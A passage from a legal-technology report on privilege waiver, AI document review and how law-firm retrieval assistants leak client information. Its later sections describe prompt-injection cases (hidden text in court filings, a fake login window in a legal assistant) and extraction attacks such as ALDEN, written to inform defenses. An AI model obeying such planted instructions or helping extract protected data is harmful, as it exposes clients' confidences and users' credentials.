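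In October 2017, the district judge reversed the magistrate judge's finding of waiver in *Harleysville Insurance Company v. Holding Funeral Home, Inc* (Jones, 2017). Jones reasoned that the link worked like a password because its address contained 32 random characters, and that no search engine listed the folder. He compared it to a briefcase buried somewhere in a large park rather than one left on a bench. The investigator had also believed that the link would expire, and Harleysville's lawyers asked for the file back within four days of finding out. Jones replaced the fine with a ban on using the privileged material, or anything learned from it, in that case or related civil cases. Articles from the spring of 2017 predate the reversal and describe the link as a waiver, so lawyers who cite *Harleysville* should check which ruling they are reading.

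The decision gives limited support to a firm that uploads files by mistake. Jones applied Virginia law to privilege and Rule 502(b) to work product, but he didn't explain why an upload to Box counted as a disclosure made in a federal proceeding. Perhaps it was enough that the lawsuit was already pending and the funeral home's lawyers got the link through a subpoena in it.

His reasoning about the link also doesn't apply to a retrieval-augmented assistant. The Box folder was safe in practice because no stranger could guess its address, but an outsider who shares an assistant's workspace can receive a memo's contents without knowing where it is stored.

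### Whether a court order could cover the upload

Part (d) is worded more broadly than parts (a) and (b) because it covers a disclosure "connected with" the pending litigation, not only one made "in a federal proceeding." Sending Alder's files to a provider so that Alder's lawyers can prepare for trial is connected with the litigation in the ordinary sense of the words. A court can also protect deliberate disclosures, so it wouldn't matter that the lawyers meant to upload the files.

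The argument against this reading is that the committee was thinking about documents that one side gives the other. All its examples are of that kind, and its stated aim was to cut the cost of privilege review before production. McGuireWoods, a law firm, complains that some litigants and courts already stretch part (d) beyond its literal language, but here that language favors the broader reading. Protecting uploads would also save the parties money, since AI review is cheaper than paying lawyers to read everything.

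Most existing orders wouldn't cover files given to an AI provider, however, because they protect only "production." The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Proposed Protective Order* (2026), a model by Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker, protects the production of privileged documents "whether inadvertent or otherwise" and provides for the maximum protection that part (d) allows. The title of the *Model Draft of a Rule 502(d) Order* in the Fordham Law Review likewise refers to information "Produced by a Party." Giving a file to one's own provider isn't production. The law firm Fredrikson describes a 502(d) order as a safety net for privileged material that a firm accidentally processes through an AI platform, but that is true only if the order's wording covers such processing.

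To cover AI providers, an order might state that disclosing privileged or protected material to a company that supplies AI, search or document-review services, in order to prepare the case, does not waive protection in that case or any other federal or state proceeding. It would help if the order also required the provider to keep the material confidential and stated that the reasonable-steps test in Rule 502(b) doesn't apply. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause.

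Even a well-written clause could protect only what Alder's lawyers upload for that case, not the rest of a firm-wide index, which holds files from other clients and disputes. An order could also deal with the waiver issue in Rakoff's footnote, but it couldn't help a client like Heppner, because it can't make something privileged that never was.

### When an AI screen misses privileged documents

Rule 502 clearly applies when a firm uses AI to decide which documents to withhold and the AI makes a mistake. Suppose the supplier sues Alder in federal court. Alder's lawyers collect 200,000 documents, of which 2 percent, or 4,000, are privileged. Their AI system finds 95 percent of these, so they withhold 3,800. If the system flags nothing else and the lawyers produce the other 196,200 documents, the supplier receives 200 privileged documents, about one in every thousand produced.

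The supplier could argue that the disclosure wasn't inadvertent, because lawyers who rely on a screen they know to be 95 percent accurate expect to hand over some privileged documents. That argument shouldn't succeed, because the lawyers meant to withhold all 4,000 and didn't know which ones the system had missed. Human reviewers also make mistakes at a predictable rate.

Alder's harder task is proving that it took reasonable steps. Under the committee's 2007 note, a party that screens with "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" may have done enough, depending on the circumstances. A language model seems to fit that description. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), a federal court in California has since treated a generative AI tool as a form of technology-assisted review, the older software that learns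 from lawyers' decisions which documents are relevant. That case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, was about how the company searched for relevant documents, not about privilege, but it suggests that using AI won't count against Alder. The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) concludes that the sampling and validation around the tool made the review defensible.

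Two decisions from 2026 show what happens when a party can't prove that it made such checks. In *Wilson Aerospace v. Boeing*, Wilson produced 31,393 documents, about 2 percent of them privileged. Some of these were in folders named "Lawsuit" and "Lawsuit Research," and Boeing noticed 181 within days. Wilson said it had filtered for lawyers' names and email addresses but refused to disclose its search terms, arguing that they were work product (Berman, 2026, *Privilege Waived Because Pre-Production Measures Were Not Shown to Be Reasonable*). The judge found that Wilson had waived privilege. Searching for basic terms such as "attorney client" or "privilege" would have caught at least 82 of the documents.

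The other is Subramanian, in *United States v. McDermott*, a criminal case in Manhattan. A lender called Arena had voluntarily given prosecutors about 22,000 documents about the defendant, Max McDermott. Arena's lawyers wanted to include emails between Arena and McDermott's side, so they told their vendor to treat as non-privileged any document that contained a privilege term along with one of seven other terms, including "McDermott." The instruction also released thousands of emails in which Arena and its own lawyers discussed him. About 5,400 of the documents, or 24 percent, were privileged. One lawyer asked for a sample of 50 documents to check, but nobody stated under oath that they had read it.

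Arena asked for its documents back within 24 hours of learning of the mistake, which would probably have met the third condition, but it lost on the second. The judge held that a party's precautions must be reasonable "in the aggregate," so hiring good lawyers and running some searches didn't make up for a bad instruction and no real checking. He also ruled that Arena couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the people it had hired. Someone could easily make the same mistake in a prompt, for example by telling a language model that emails mentioning the supplier aren't privileged.

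The proportion of privileged documents in a production isn't decisive, but judges look at it for signs of carelessness. McDermott's expert put the usual figure "well below one percent" when lawyers check their work properly. K&L Gates' *Prowess, Inc. v. Raysearch Labs. AB* describes a case in which trained and supervised reviewers let through 16 documents out of 60,000 and the court found no waiver. Some older decisions cited in *McDermott* found waiver at rates not far above Alder's.

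| Case | Produced | Privileged | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prowess v. RaySearch* (2013) | 60,000 documents | 16 | 0.03% | No waiver |
| Alder's example | 196,200 documents | 200 | 0.1% | |
| *Amgen v. Hoechst* (2000) | 70,000 documents | About 200 | 0.3% | Waiver |
| *Marrero Hernandez v. Esso* (2006) | 400,000 pages | 2,000 | 0.5% | Waiver |
| *Wilson v. Boeing* (2026) | 31,393 documents | 576 claimed | 1.8% | Waiver |
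| *United States v. McDermott* (2026) | About 22,000 documents | About 5,400 | 24% | Waiver |

Alder's share of privileged documents looks good partly because its lawyers produced nearly everything. Subramanian compared the number of privileged documents with the number produced, not the number reviewed. If only 20,000 documents had fallen within the supplier's requests and all 200 misses had been among them, the share would have been 1 percent, ten times higher, even though the AI had performed just as well.

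Checking for errors this rare takes a large sample. If Alder's lawyers read 50 random documents before producing the 196,200, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding none of the 200 privileged documents. McDermott's expert recommended a sample of 2,400 for Arena's production. A sample of that size from Alder's production would contain two or three of the privileged documents on average, with about a 9 percent chance of containing none. Finding even two would help, because they might have something in common. For example, the AI might recognize letters from lawyers but miss an engineer's email repeating what a lawyer told him, and the team could then search for similar emails.

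Alder also has to prove all this with specific facts. Its lawyers would be better off showing the judge their privilege instructions to the AI and their test results, because Wilson lost partly by refusing to explain its filters. They would also do well to keep strategy out of those instructions. Alder could claim that the instructions are work product, since the court in *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017) protected a party's training of its review software, but withholding them would carry the same risk Wilson took. Favro's *Protecting Privilege and Work Product in Discovery After Heppner and Warner* advises lawyers to direct AI document review themselves and record how they supervise the vendor, which would also produce the evidence Alder needs here.

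The third condition is easier to meet. Alder doesn't have to search its production again for mistakes, but it must follow up on any obvious sign of one. If the supplier's lawyers return a privileged email, Alder's lawyers should promptly and formally ask for it back and look for others like it. In *Wilson*, the company went about two weeks without identifying any document it wanted returned.

Alder should keep its privilege under 502(b) if its lawyers tested the AI on this collection, supplemented it with simple searches, read a reasonable sample and acted within days. K&L Gates' *Court Articulates Analysis Under FRE 502* describes *Coburn*, a decision that rejected a demand for "all reasonable means" because the rule requires only reasonable steps. Alder's claim would be much weaker if it had relied on a vendor's claim of 95 percent accuracy, or if the 200 included files named "Complaint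 Draft," as Wilson's did.

A 502(d) order would avoid nearly all of this argument. If the order preserves privilege regardless of how careful the production was, Alder's lawyers ask for the 200 documents and the supplier returns them. Nobody examines the AI, and Alder's lenders, customers and other opponents can't later claim a waiver in their own lawsuits. The supplier's lawyers may still have read the documents, though, so the screen is worth doing even with an order.

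Alder must also ask for the documents back. McGuireWoods argues that an order under part (d) allows a party to retrieve privileged documents, but not to let its opponent keep using them. The Sedona Conference, a group of lawyers and judges who write guidance on litigation, adds in its 2022 *Commentary on the Effective Use of Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) Orders* that an order doesn't cover a party's own use of privileged material to prove its case.

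### Getting an order in 2026

Some judges have become reluctant to grant these orders when one side objects. In July 2026, in *In re Class Action Settlement Administration Litigation*, the defendants asked for an order protecting disclosures no matter how careless, while the plaintiffs wanted the ordinary test in Rule 502(b). Judge John Bates agreed with the plaintiffs. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) reports that he worried about "belated clawbacks," in which a party demands a document back after its opponent has used it in a motion or deposition.

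Favro, in *Addressing the Shifting Landscape for Rule 502(d) Non-Waiver Orders*, objects that neither the rule nor its note requires consent. He is right about the note, in which the committee wrote that party agreement "should not be a condition of enforceability." Bates's concern is real, but a judge could address it by setting a deadline for demanding documents back once the other side has used them. An order covering uploads to a party's own provider shouldn't raise the concern, since the opponent never receives those documents.

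The wording of an order also matters after the judge signs it, because some courts have applied the test in part (b) when an order didn't clearly replace it. In *Wilson*, a protective order allowed the parties to recover privileged documents, but Wilson lost that protection by failing to meet the order's requirements. Amazon fared better in *FTC v. Amazon* (September 2025). After a second privilege review, it demanded some documents back under a 502(d) order, and the government argued that it had produced them intentionally. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* cites the case as an example of courts upholding properly drafted orders.

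Amendments to the Civil Rules that took effect in December 2025 prompt parties to discuss early how they will handle privilege claims, and let judges put any Rule 502 agreement in the scheduling order, according to EDRM's *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (2026). The amendments don't mention AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) was considering an AI rule at the time, but it covered machine-generated evidence at trial, not waiver. The committee declined to advance that rule in May 2026, according to Baker Botts (2026).

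The closest thing to an AI version of Rule 502 is an order the parties wrote themselves in *James v. Cerebras*, where authors are suing an AI company over its use of pirated books as training data. In July 2026 a California magistrate judge approved the parties' agreement on reviewing documents with AI, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). Each side must disclose its prompts and test a sample of the documents its AI excludes as irrelevant, expecting no more than 3 percent of them to be relevant. Under a clause based on Rule 502(d) and (e), producing a privileged document does not waive its protection in any proceeding. Twigger adds in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that people must confirm the AI's privilege decisions and that the AI must run inside the secure system that holds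 the documents.

Alder's lawyers shouldn't copy these terms without changes. If people check only the documents the AI flagged, they will read the 3,800 it found and none of the 200 it missed, so they also need to sample the unflagged documents. The 3 percent limit also wouldn't work as a test for privilege. Only 2 percent of Alder's documents are privileged, so its lawyers could meet that limit by producing the entire collection without screening it.

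## How retrieval can expose one client's information to another

Rule 502 can restore privilege after a document reaches an opponent, but it can't undo what a colleague has learned from an assistant. Once Birch's lawyer sees Alder's settlement ceiling, the harm is done, so the firm needs a system that doesn't retrieve the memo for her at all.

Researchers have not studied this kind of leak much. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences and found that 92 percent dealt with training data that models memorize or with cryptographic protection for chats. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and found that only 16 covered authorized users. Birch's lawyer is an authorized user and isn't attacking the system.

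### Files indexed without their access rights

The simplest leak happens when the software indexes one client's memo without the list of people who may open it. Anyone at the firm who asks a related question can then get a paragraph of it. The document system would still block a lawyer working for another client from opening the memo, so an administrator who checked that system would see nothing wrong.

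A law firm can use two test accounts before launch to find out whether retrieval bypasses its access permissions. It could put a made-up memo for an invented client behind an ethical wall and ask about it from an account on each side. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with the same problem in shared code indexes, treats identical answers to users with different permissions as a sign that the index bypasses those permissions.

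A firm can prevent this by storing access rights with each passage and returning only passages whose rights allow the user to see them. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a change in rights then requires updating every affected passage. If a matter has 20,000 documents of 30 passages each, blocking one lawyer means updating 600,000 labels. The firm can avoid most of this work by labeling each passage with its matter number, which rarely changes, and looking up who may see that matter when somebody asks a question.

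The labels also have to be correct, and a misfiled document has a wrong label from the start. Liu and colleagues report that one family of defenses stayed vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that permission rules should stay outside the language model and give the same result every time. A language model could read a memo and recognize a client's secret, but it also makes mistakes when deciding who should see what. Liu and colleagues put the accuracy of *ARBITER* (2025), a system that uses a model this way, at 85 percent over 389 queries, or about 58 wrong decisions, some letting people see too much and some too little. A simple fixed filter did better. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026) never reads the wording of a request, so a user cannot get a file released by rephrasing one. It applies a policy written by an accountable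 authority, which in a law firm would sensibly be whoever already decides on conflicts of interest.

### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the firm has put Alder's matter behind an ethical wall that excludes Birch's lawyer. She asks the assistant for the settlement range in supplier disputes, and it looks for the ten passages closest to her question. Seven come from Alder's file, because the memo, its earlier drafts and the covering emails all discuss the same subject. The other three come from files she is allowed to open.

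If the system filters after the search, it finds all ten, discards Alder's seven and gives the language model three. If it filters before the search, it searches only the files she may open, so it can still return ten. The seven replacements match her question less closely than Alder's did, but they are the best material she is entitled to.

An answer based on three passages is thin, and she may wrongly conclude that the firm knows little about the subject. Some systems compensate by fetching more passages at the start. If the wall blocks 70 percent of the results throughout the list, fetching 40 leaves 12. But nobody knows the percentage in advance, and a matter with dozens of near-identical drafts could fill all 40 places.

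In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Sibo Liu (2026) used 10,000 invented conversation histories to test a personal AI agent that learned facts from one group of people and later talked to another. With no permission check, facts the second group was not allowed to see appeared in 82 percent of the material sent to the model. When the system checked permissions before ranking the results, none appeared in 200,000 cases. The share of relevant, permitted facts that reached the top five results also rose by 30 percentage points, because forbidden facts no longer took up places.

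Both kinds of filter protect Alder equally well when they work, since no Alder text reaches Birch's lawyer or the language model. But a late filter is the only safeguard between the retrieved Alder passages and the model, so if it fails, the model receives them. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which late filtering exposed unauthorized text in 86.1 percent of queries. That figure probably counts text the software fetched before the check, not text a user read, so it measures how often the system relied on the filter to remove unauthorized text.

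*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated the kinds of bugs that occur in real filtering code. Two of 1,000 queries leaked data, compared with none when the database itself enforced the permissions. At two leaks per 1,000 queries, a firm whose lawyers ask 5,000 questions a day would have ten leaks a day, although a real rate would depend on the firm's own bugs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates late filtering as insufficient on its own.

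Filtering early can make a search miss documents the user is allowed to see. Most large indexes follow links from one similar passage to the next and stop when the results look good enough, rather than comparing the question with every passage. If a user may see only a small part of the collection, the search can stop before it reaches the permitted passages. A firm should therefore test whether a lawyer with few permissions can still find documents she is known to have access to.

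An assistant can also reveal confidential information in the way it refuses a request. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) describes a test in which Microsoft's Copilot replied that it had found an email about an invented project but couldn't disclose its contents. That reply is harmless when a user asks about her own mail, but it would tell Birch's lawyer that the firm holds a restricted file on the subject she asked about. For a secret takeover, the file's existence may be more sensitive than anything in it.

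### Access rights that have gone stale

An early filter usually works from a copy of the firm's access rights, which may be out of date. Suppose the index gets a fresh copy at 2 a.m. every day. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the firm puts up the wall and the document system blocks Birch's lawyer at once. The index still lists her as permitted until 2 a.m. on Wednesday, so the assistant keeps giving her Alder's passages for 17 hours. The gap could be almost 24 hours if the wall went up just after 2 a.m., and almost 48 if the next update also failed.

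A late filter handles this better. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the guidance for an open-source permission system, describes checking each retrieved document against the user's permissions before the model sees it. If that check uses the live records, the wall applies as soon as it goes up. The safest design uses an early filter for quality and a live check afterward.

| Design | Passages the model gets when the wall is weeks old | Passages the model gets when the wall went up this morning |
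|---|---|---|
| No filter | Ten, seven of them Alder's | Ten, seven of them Alder's |
| Filter after search, live rights | Three | Three |
| Filter before search, nightly copy of rights | Ten, all permitted | Ten, seven of them Alder's |
| Filter before search, then a live check | Ten, all permitted | Three, until the next update |

The nightly schedule is a choice, and updates can run more often. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) describes a system that checked its source for changes every two seconds. New documents entered the index after 0.9 seconds on average and 2.0 seconds at most. The test covered 39 new documents but no changes to access rights. A wall around a large matter would take longer to apply if every passage had its own access list.

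The delay could also help an opponent seeking to disqualify the firm. Under Model Rule 1.10, a firm that hires a lawyer with a conflict from a previous job can keep the matter if, among other conditions, she is "timely screened" from it. The opponent could point out that the firm's AI assistant did not apply the screen for most of a day.

To find out whether anything leaked, the firm has to compare when the wall was set up with when the index applied it, then read the queries made in between. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) sets two requirements that would help. A system should check permission at every retrieval, and it should be able to identify every later result that drew on a wrongful retrieval. Checking at every retrieval matters for long tasks. If an AI agent researches for Birch from 8:55 until noon, a permission check made only at the start would let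 it read Alder's file all morning.

A system can still return a file that is marked off limits. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) proposes a safeguard for AI agents' saved memory that starts by dropping any record the memory store has already marked as revoked.

### An index shared between customers

When a provider hosts the assistant, passages from the firm's files may sit in the same database as those of other law firms, separated only by a customer label. If the software fails to apply the label, one firm's lawyers can receive another firm's files. The firm whose files leaked may never notice, because the passages appear on the other firm's screens.

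The strongest control is a separate index for each customer. Inside a firm, the same approach suits a few very sensitive matters, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that it duplicates documents and that the number of indexes grows rapidly as the combinations of permissions multiply. Alternatively, the database can apply the customer's identity to every search, so that a programmer can't leave it out. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Liu and colleagues) and *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) both report that this removed leakage between customers.

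Some researchers transform each group's embeddings differently, so that a question from one group doesn't match another's passages. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) studies the security of these schemes. Even if a scheme keeps another customer's passages out of search results, someone who obtains the embeddings may still learn something from them.

A flaw in a legal AI product shows that an assistant's credentials can also expose client files. In *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025), a security researcher describes a site run by Filevine, which sells software to law firms. One of the site's web addresses required no login and returned an administrator's key to a law firm's entire file store on Box. A search for "confidential" produced nearly 100,000 results. The researcher stopped, told Filevine on October 27, 2025, and received confirmation of a fix on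 November 21. Only one firm was affected, and the account doesn't suggest that anyone else used the key.

No permission filter would have helped, because the key gave access to everything. A safer assistant would fetch files with the credentials of the lawyer asking the question, so that a stolen key would give access only to the files she could open herself. Break-ins that don't involve retrieval can expose as much. According to ComplexDiscovery, an intruder got into the data-migration system of DocketWise, which makes software for immigration lawyers, and exposed the personal information of 116,666 people. That breach is a reason to count the copies of client files that a new assistant creates.

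### Summaries, saved memory and cached answers

A partner with permission to read several clients' files might ask the assistant to compare their settlement positions and save the result in a shared folder. The comparison contains Alder's settlement ceiling but has the folder's permissions, not the memo's. When Birch's lawyer asks her question, the assistant can retrieve the comparison without violating the permissions it checks. The comparison may not name Alder, so even a careful reader might not notice that it contains another client's information.

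An assistant's saved memory creates the same problem even if nobody saves a document. If the assistant records during work for Alder that the firm advised settling below a certain figure, that note could later affect an answer about Birch.

Under Sibo Liu's rule for such cases, anything made from several sources may be read only by people who may read all of those sources. If three lawyers may read the Alder memo and only one of them may also read another client's memo, only that lawyer may read a summary of both. The partner who asks for a comparison of ten matters might be the only person allowed to read it. A firm can avoid this by summarizing each matter separately. Someone with authority can also release a particular item to more people, but in Liu's design that permission doesn't extend to new documents made from it.

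To apply the rule, the assistant has to record which sources went into everything it saves. The firm could also use this record to find leaks, by searching for saved items whose readers have no right to see one of the sources. Without the record, the firm would have to read each item and guess where the facts came from.

Cached answers can also bypass the filter. To save time and money, some systems store answers and reuse them for similar questions. If Alder's lawyer asked about settlement ranges on Monday, Birch's lawyer could receive the stored answer on Tuesday. The assistant doesn't run a new search, so a filter attached to the search never runs. An unusually fast answer, or a log entry with no retrieved passages, suggests that the answer came from the cache. The firm can limit reuse to the same matter, or have the system check the user's rights to the original sources before reusing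 an answer. Either way, it should clear the cache when a wall goes up.

### Embeddings and deleted files

Someone who obtains a copy of the index can try to turn its embeddings back into text. This leak would not show up in the assistant's answers, so the firm would have to detect it from the database's access logs.

The results vary widely. Liu and colleagues describe one experiment in which the recovered text scored 83 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording where 100 is a perfect match. Encrypting the embeddings while keeping them searchable cut the score to 12. In another experiment, on clinical notes, an off-the-shelf attack recovered almost nothing even without a defense. Legal memos are also specialized text, so they might be harder to recover than everyday writing, but a low score could equally mean that the attack was weak.

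Encrypting the embeddings helps only if the firm also protects the readable passages that the index normally stores beside them.

Deletion is a more practical concern because some databases mark an embedding as deleted but leave it in place until someone rebuilds the index. Liu and colleagues report that researchers recovered part of the text from these embeddings. If Alder asks the firm to remove its memo, the firm should ask its provider when the data will be physically erased, since it may remain after searches stop finding the memo.

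### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, so a sentence inside a retrieved document can act as a command. For example, the supplier suing Alder could hide such a sentence in a file it hands over during the lawsuit. If Alder's lawyer indexes the file and asks the assistant to compare it with the settlement memo, the model might write a slanted summary. It might also pass information to an outsider if the software lets it load web pages or send messages. A permission filter can't prevent this because Alder's lawyer is entitled to read both documents.

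Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, describe three real attempts at prompt injection. In one, in July 2026, a man representing himself in Connecticut hid a message to AI systems in a court filing, in tiny white type. The court used no AI on its filings, and the judge spotted the text on a printout. In another, two months earlier, lawyers in Brazil hid an instruction in a filing for a labor court, whose AI system flagged it before the model read it.

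The security company PromptArmor tested Vincent AI, a legal assistant, by hiding text in a document, disguised as a witness quotation. When Vincent extracted the quotations, it displayed a fake login window that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. PromptArmor found no sign that one customer's data could reach another this way, but a stolen password would give the attacker access to everything in that lawyer's account. The company behind Vincent fixed the flaw.

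Microsoft's Copilot had a related flaw. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security found a way around the protections that limit Copilot to a user's own files, which could have exposed emails, spreadsheets and chats. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

Lee and Wood advise checking documents when they enter the system, because a reader of the finished summary can't tell whose instructions shaped it. They also suggest ranking tools by what the tools can do with their output. As its own precaution, a firm could keep an opponent's documents in a separate workspace, so that the model never reads them together with the firm's advice.

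### What the extraction experiments found

Researchers have also measured how much information a determined user can extract from a retrieval system. In an early study, *The Good and the Bad*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) combined an ordinary-looking question, which made the system retrieve private passages, with a request that the model repeat what it had been given. The questions tended to cover the same topics, so they kept retrieving the same passages.

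In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) present attack software that reads each answer, estimates which topics the hidden collection covers, and aims the next question at a topic it hasn't explored. They tested it on doctor-patient conversations, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and invented financial documents. The targeted system retrieved three passages for each question, and the attacker asked 250 questions.

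On the emails, between 86 and 93 percent of ALDEN's questions leaked at least one piece of personal information, depending on the language model, compared with 12 to 27 percent for Zeng's attack. With ChatGPT-4, ALDEN's 250 questions extracted 711 different email passages, out of a possible 750. Generating the questions with a small commercial model would cost about two cents in total.

These results have two limits. The models tested are several generations old, and current ones may be harder to trick. More importantly, the test systems had no access controls or other built-in defenses, so the attacker could reach the whole collection. In a firm that filters by permission before searching, the same attack would mostly give a lawyer documents she could already open. The attack would be much more serious against an assistant that clients can use, or one that searches every matter for every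 user.

Defenses that work on the text or the questions have been less convincing than access controls. In their own test on 192 documents, Liu and colleagues used a guard that removed any run of eight words copied from a protected source. The guard stopped long verbatim copying completely, but an attacker who asked three questions, adjusting each to the last answer, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts. Alder faces the same risk because its secret is one number, which the model could reveal without copying a phrase.

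In *RAG-CT*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tries to detect and block an attacker's questions. An ordinary question tends to match several passages about equally well, while an attack aimed at one person's details often matches one passage far better than the rest. The system combines how evenly the match scores are spread with how far the best one is ahead of the second, and blocks the question if the combined score is too high. On the medical conversations, with a small Llama 2 model, it cut the success rate of Zeng's attack from 75 percent to zero, and that of the strongest attack in the test from 93 percent to 8 percent.

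RAG-CT might work badly in a law firm. If Alder's lawyer asks what the warehouse foreman said about the March delivery, one interview note should match far better than anything else, so RAG-CT would mistake her legitimate question for an attack. The researchers didn't report how often RAG-CT blocks legitimate questions. Birch's question about settlement ranges matched seven Alder passages about equally well, so RAG-CT would probably let it through.

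The two papers also report different success rates for Zeng's attack on the medical conversations, 75 percent in the RAG-CT experiments and 12 percent in the ALDEN experiments. The rates differ even though the same researcher led both papers and both used a small Llama 2 model. The RAG-CT paper doesn't report a test against ALDEN. The percentages are useful for comparing methods within one paper, but they don't predict what would happen in a firm.

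| Defense | Leakage with the defense | Cost in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping passages by how closely they match the question (Zeng and colleagues) | Less copying from the sources | Answers' overlap with a reference answer fell from 0.39 to 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Replacing names and other identifiers (reported by Liu and colleagues) | Leakage rate of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on Enron emails | Search found up to 35 percent fewer relevant passages |
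| Adding random noise to embeddings (*ALDEN*) | Much less personal information, slightly fewer passages | Poor answers at high noise levels |
| Summarizing passages before the model answers (*ALDEN*) | Little change | Not reported |
| Blocking suspicious questions (*RAG-CT*) | Success rates of 0 to 8 percent | False alarms not reported |
| Checking permissions before ranking (Sibo Liu) | No forbidden item in 200,000 cases | No loss in finding permitted items |

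The last row of the table measures something different from the others, because a permission check doesn't stop a user who may read a document from copying it when they shouldn't. An ethical wall, though, depends on whether someone may read the document at all. None of the other defenses checks who is asking, so each would treat Birch's lawyer the same as Alder's.

The published success rates for defenses are probably too high. Liu and colleagues found that 92 percent of the 118 papers reported an improvement, but only 11 let the attacker learn from earlier answers. The people who tested a defense were almost always its inventors.

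### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

Microsoft lets organizations put a confidentiality label on an email and set a rule that keeps Copilot from using labeled messages. In early 2026, a coding error caused Copilot Chat to summarize labeled messages in the Drafts and Sent Items folders despite the rule. According to Office 365 IT Pros, customers first reported the error on January 21, and Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3 and was rolling out a fix by February 10.

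According to Microsoft, the Copilot fault did not let strangers read confidential emails, although news reports often described it as exposing them. The company told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the affected messages were ones the user had written, and that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see." TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* infers that whole threads may have been included, with messages from other people, but those emails would already have been in the user's own mailbox. On this account, Birch's lawyer could not have used the fault to read Alder's mail.

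If Alder's guidelines barred its documents from AI tools and its law firm relied on the label to enforce that, Copilot's processing of Alder's emails breached the guidelines, even though only the emails' author saw the result. The fault could also have weakened an ethical wall. A lawyer who worked for Alder last year and is now walled off may still have her old messages in the Sent Items folder of her own mailbox. The label might be all that keeps Copilot from using those messages in her work for Birch.

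Office 365 IT Pros tested the rule by sending a labeled message about an invented project and then asking Copilot about it. The fix had already arrived by then, and the rule worked. A firm could run the same test every week in every folder where labeled mail can end up, instead of waiting for the provider's advisory to learn of a failure.

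## Protective orders, data retention and the record of what the assistant did

A firm's assistant may also hold documents that belong to the other side. Suppose the supplier suing Alder produces 50,000 documents, and Alder's lawyers index them so they can ask the assistant about them. The supplier had to hand them over, but it can usually get a protective order, which typically requires the recipients to return or destroy the confidential documents when the case ends. Judges have begun adding AI clauses to these orders. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, counts at least five federal district courts that issued or analyzed such clauses between 2025 and early 2026.

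Most of these clauses require a firm to keep less data and delete it sooner. But a judge or prosecutor may later want to know what someone asked an AI system and which documents it searched, and a firm that has deleted those records can't answer.

### AI clauses in three cases

In *Morgan v. V2X*, Judge Dominguez Braswell protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI work and also had to decide what he could do with his former employer's confidential files. Both sides accepted that the existing protective order needed an AI clause but, according to Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery*, disagreed about its scope. She rejected both proposals and wrote her own clause.

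Under the judge's order, quoted in Smith's *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (2026), nobody may "input, upload, or submit" confidential information to an AI platform unless a contract forbids the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model." The contract must also bar the provider from passing inputs to third parties, except where that is essential to delivering the service. The provider must let users delete all the confidential data on request, according to Baker Botts' *AI On Trial* (2026).

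Baker Botts reads the clause as also requiring a guarantee against data retention. That reading would rule out any index on a provider's servers, because an index has to store the text it searches. But the clause forbids storing inputs "to train or improve" a model, which is a different purpose from answering a lawyer's questions. A right to delete data on request would also be nearly pointless if the provider could never hold any.

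The limit on disclosure is harder to satisfy. Providers' contracts normally let them comply with a subpoena, which has nothing to do with delivering the service, so a strict reader could say that no commercial provider qualifies. Alder's lawyers could deal with this by getting the supplier to agree in writing that legally compelled disclosure doesn't breach the order, provided they get notice first.

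Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that probably only enterprise services would meet her conditions, and called this a growing problem for litigants who can't afford them.

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, people who live within three miles of a Kansas City chemical plant are suing its past and present owners over its emissions. The original protective order restricted AI use only for confidential documents. Before using a tool, a party had to notify the others and give them a chance to object. A party could not let confidential information train any tool except one used exclusively in that case, and had to delete the information when the case ended. In March 2026, a *Memorandum and Order* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas extended those terms to everything the parties produce, confidential or not. The parties can't put any of it into "open" tools, which learn from what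 users submit.

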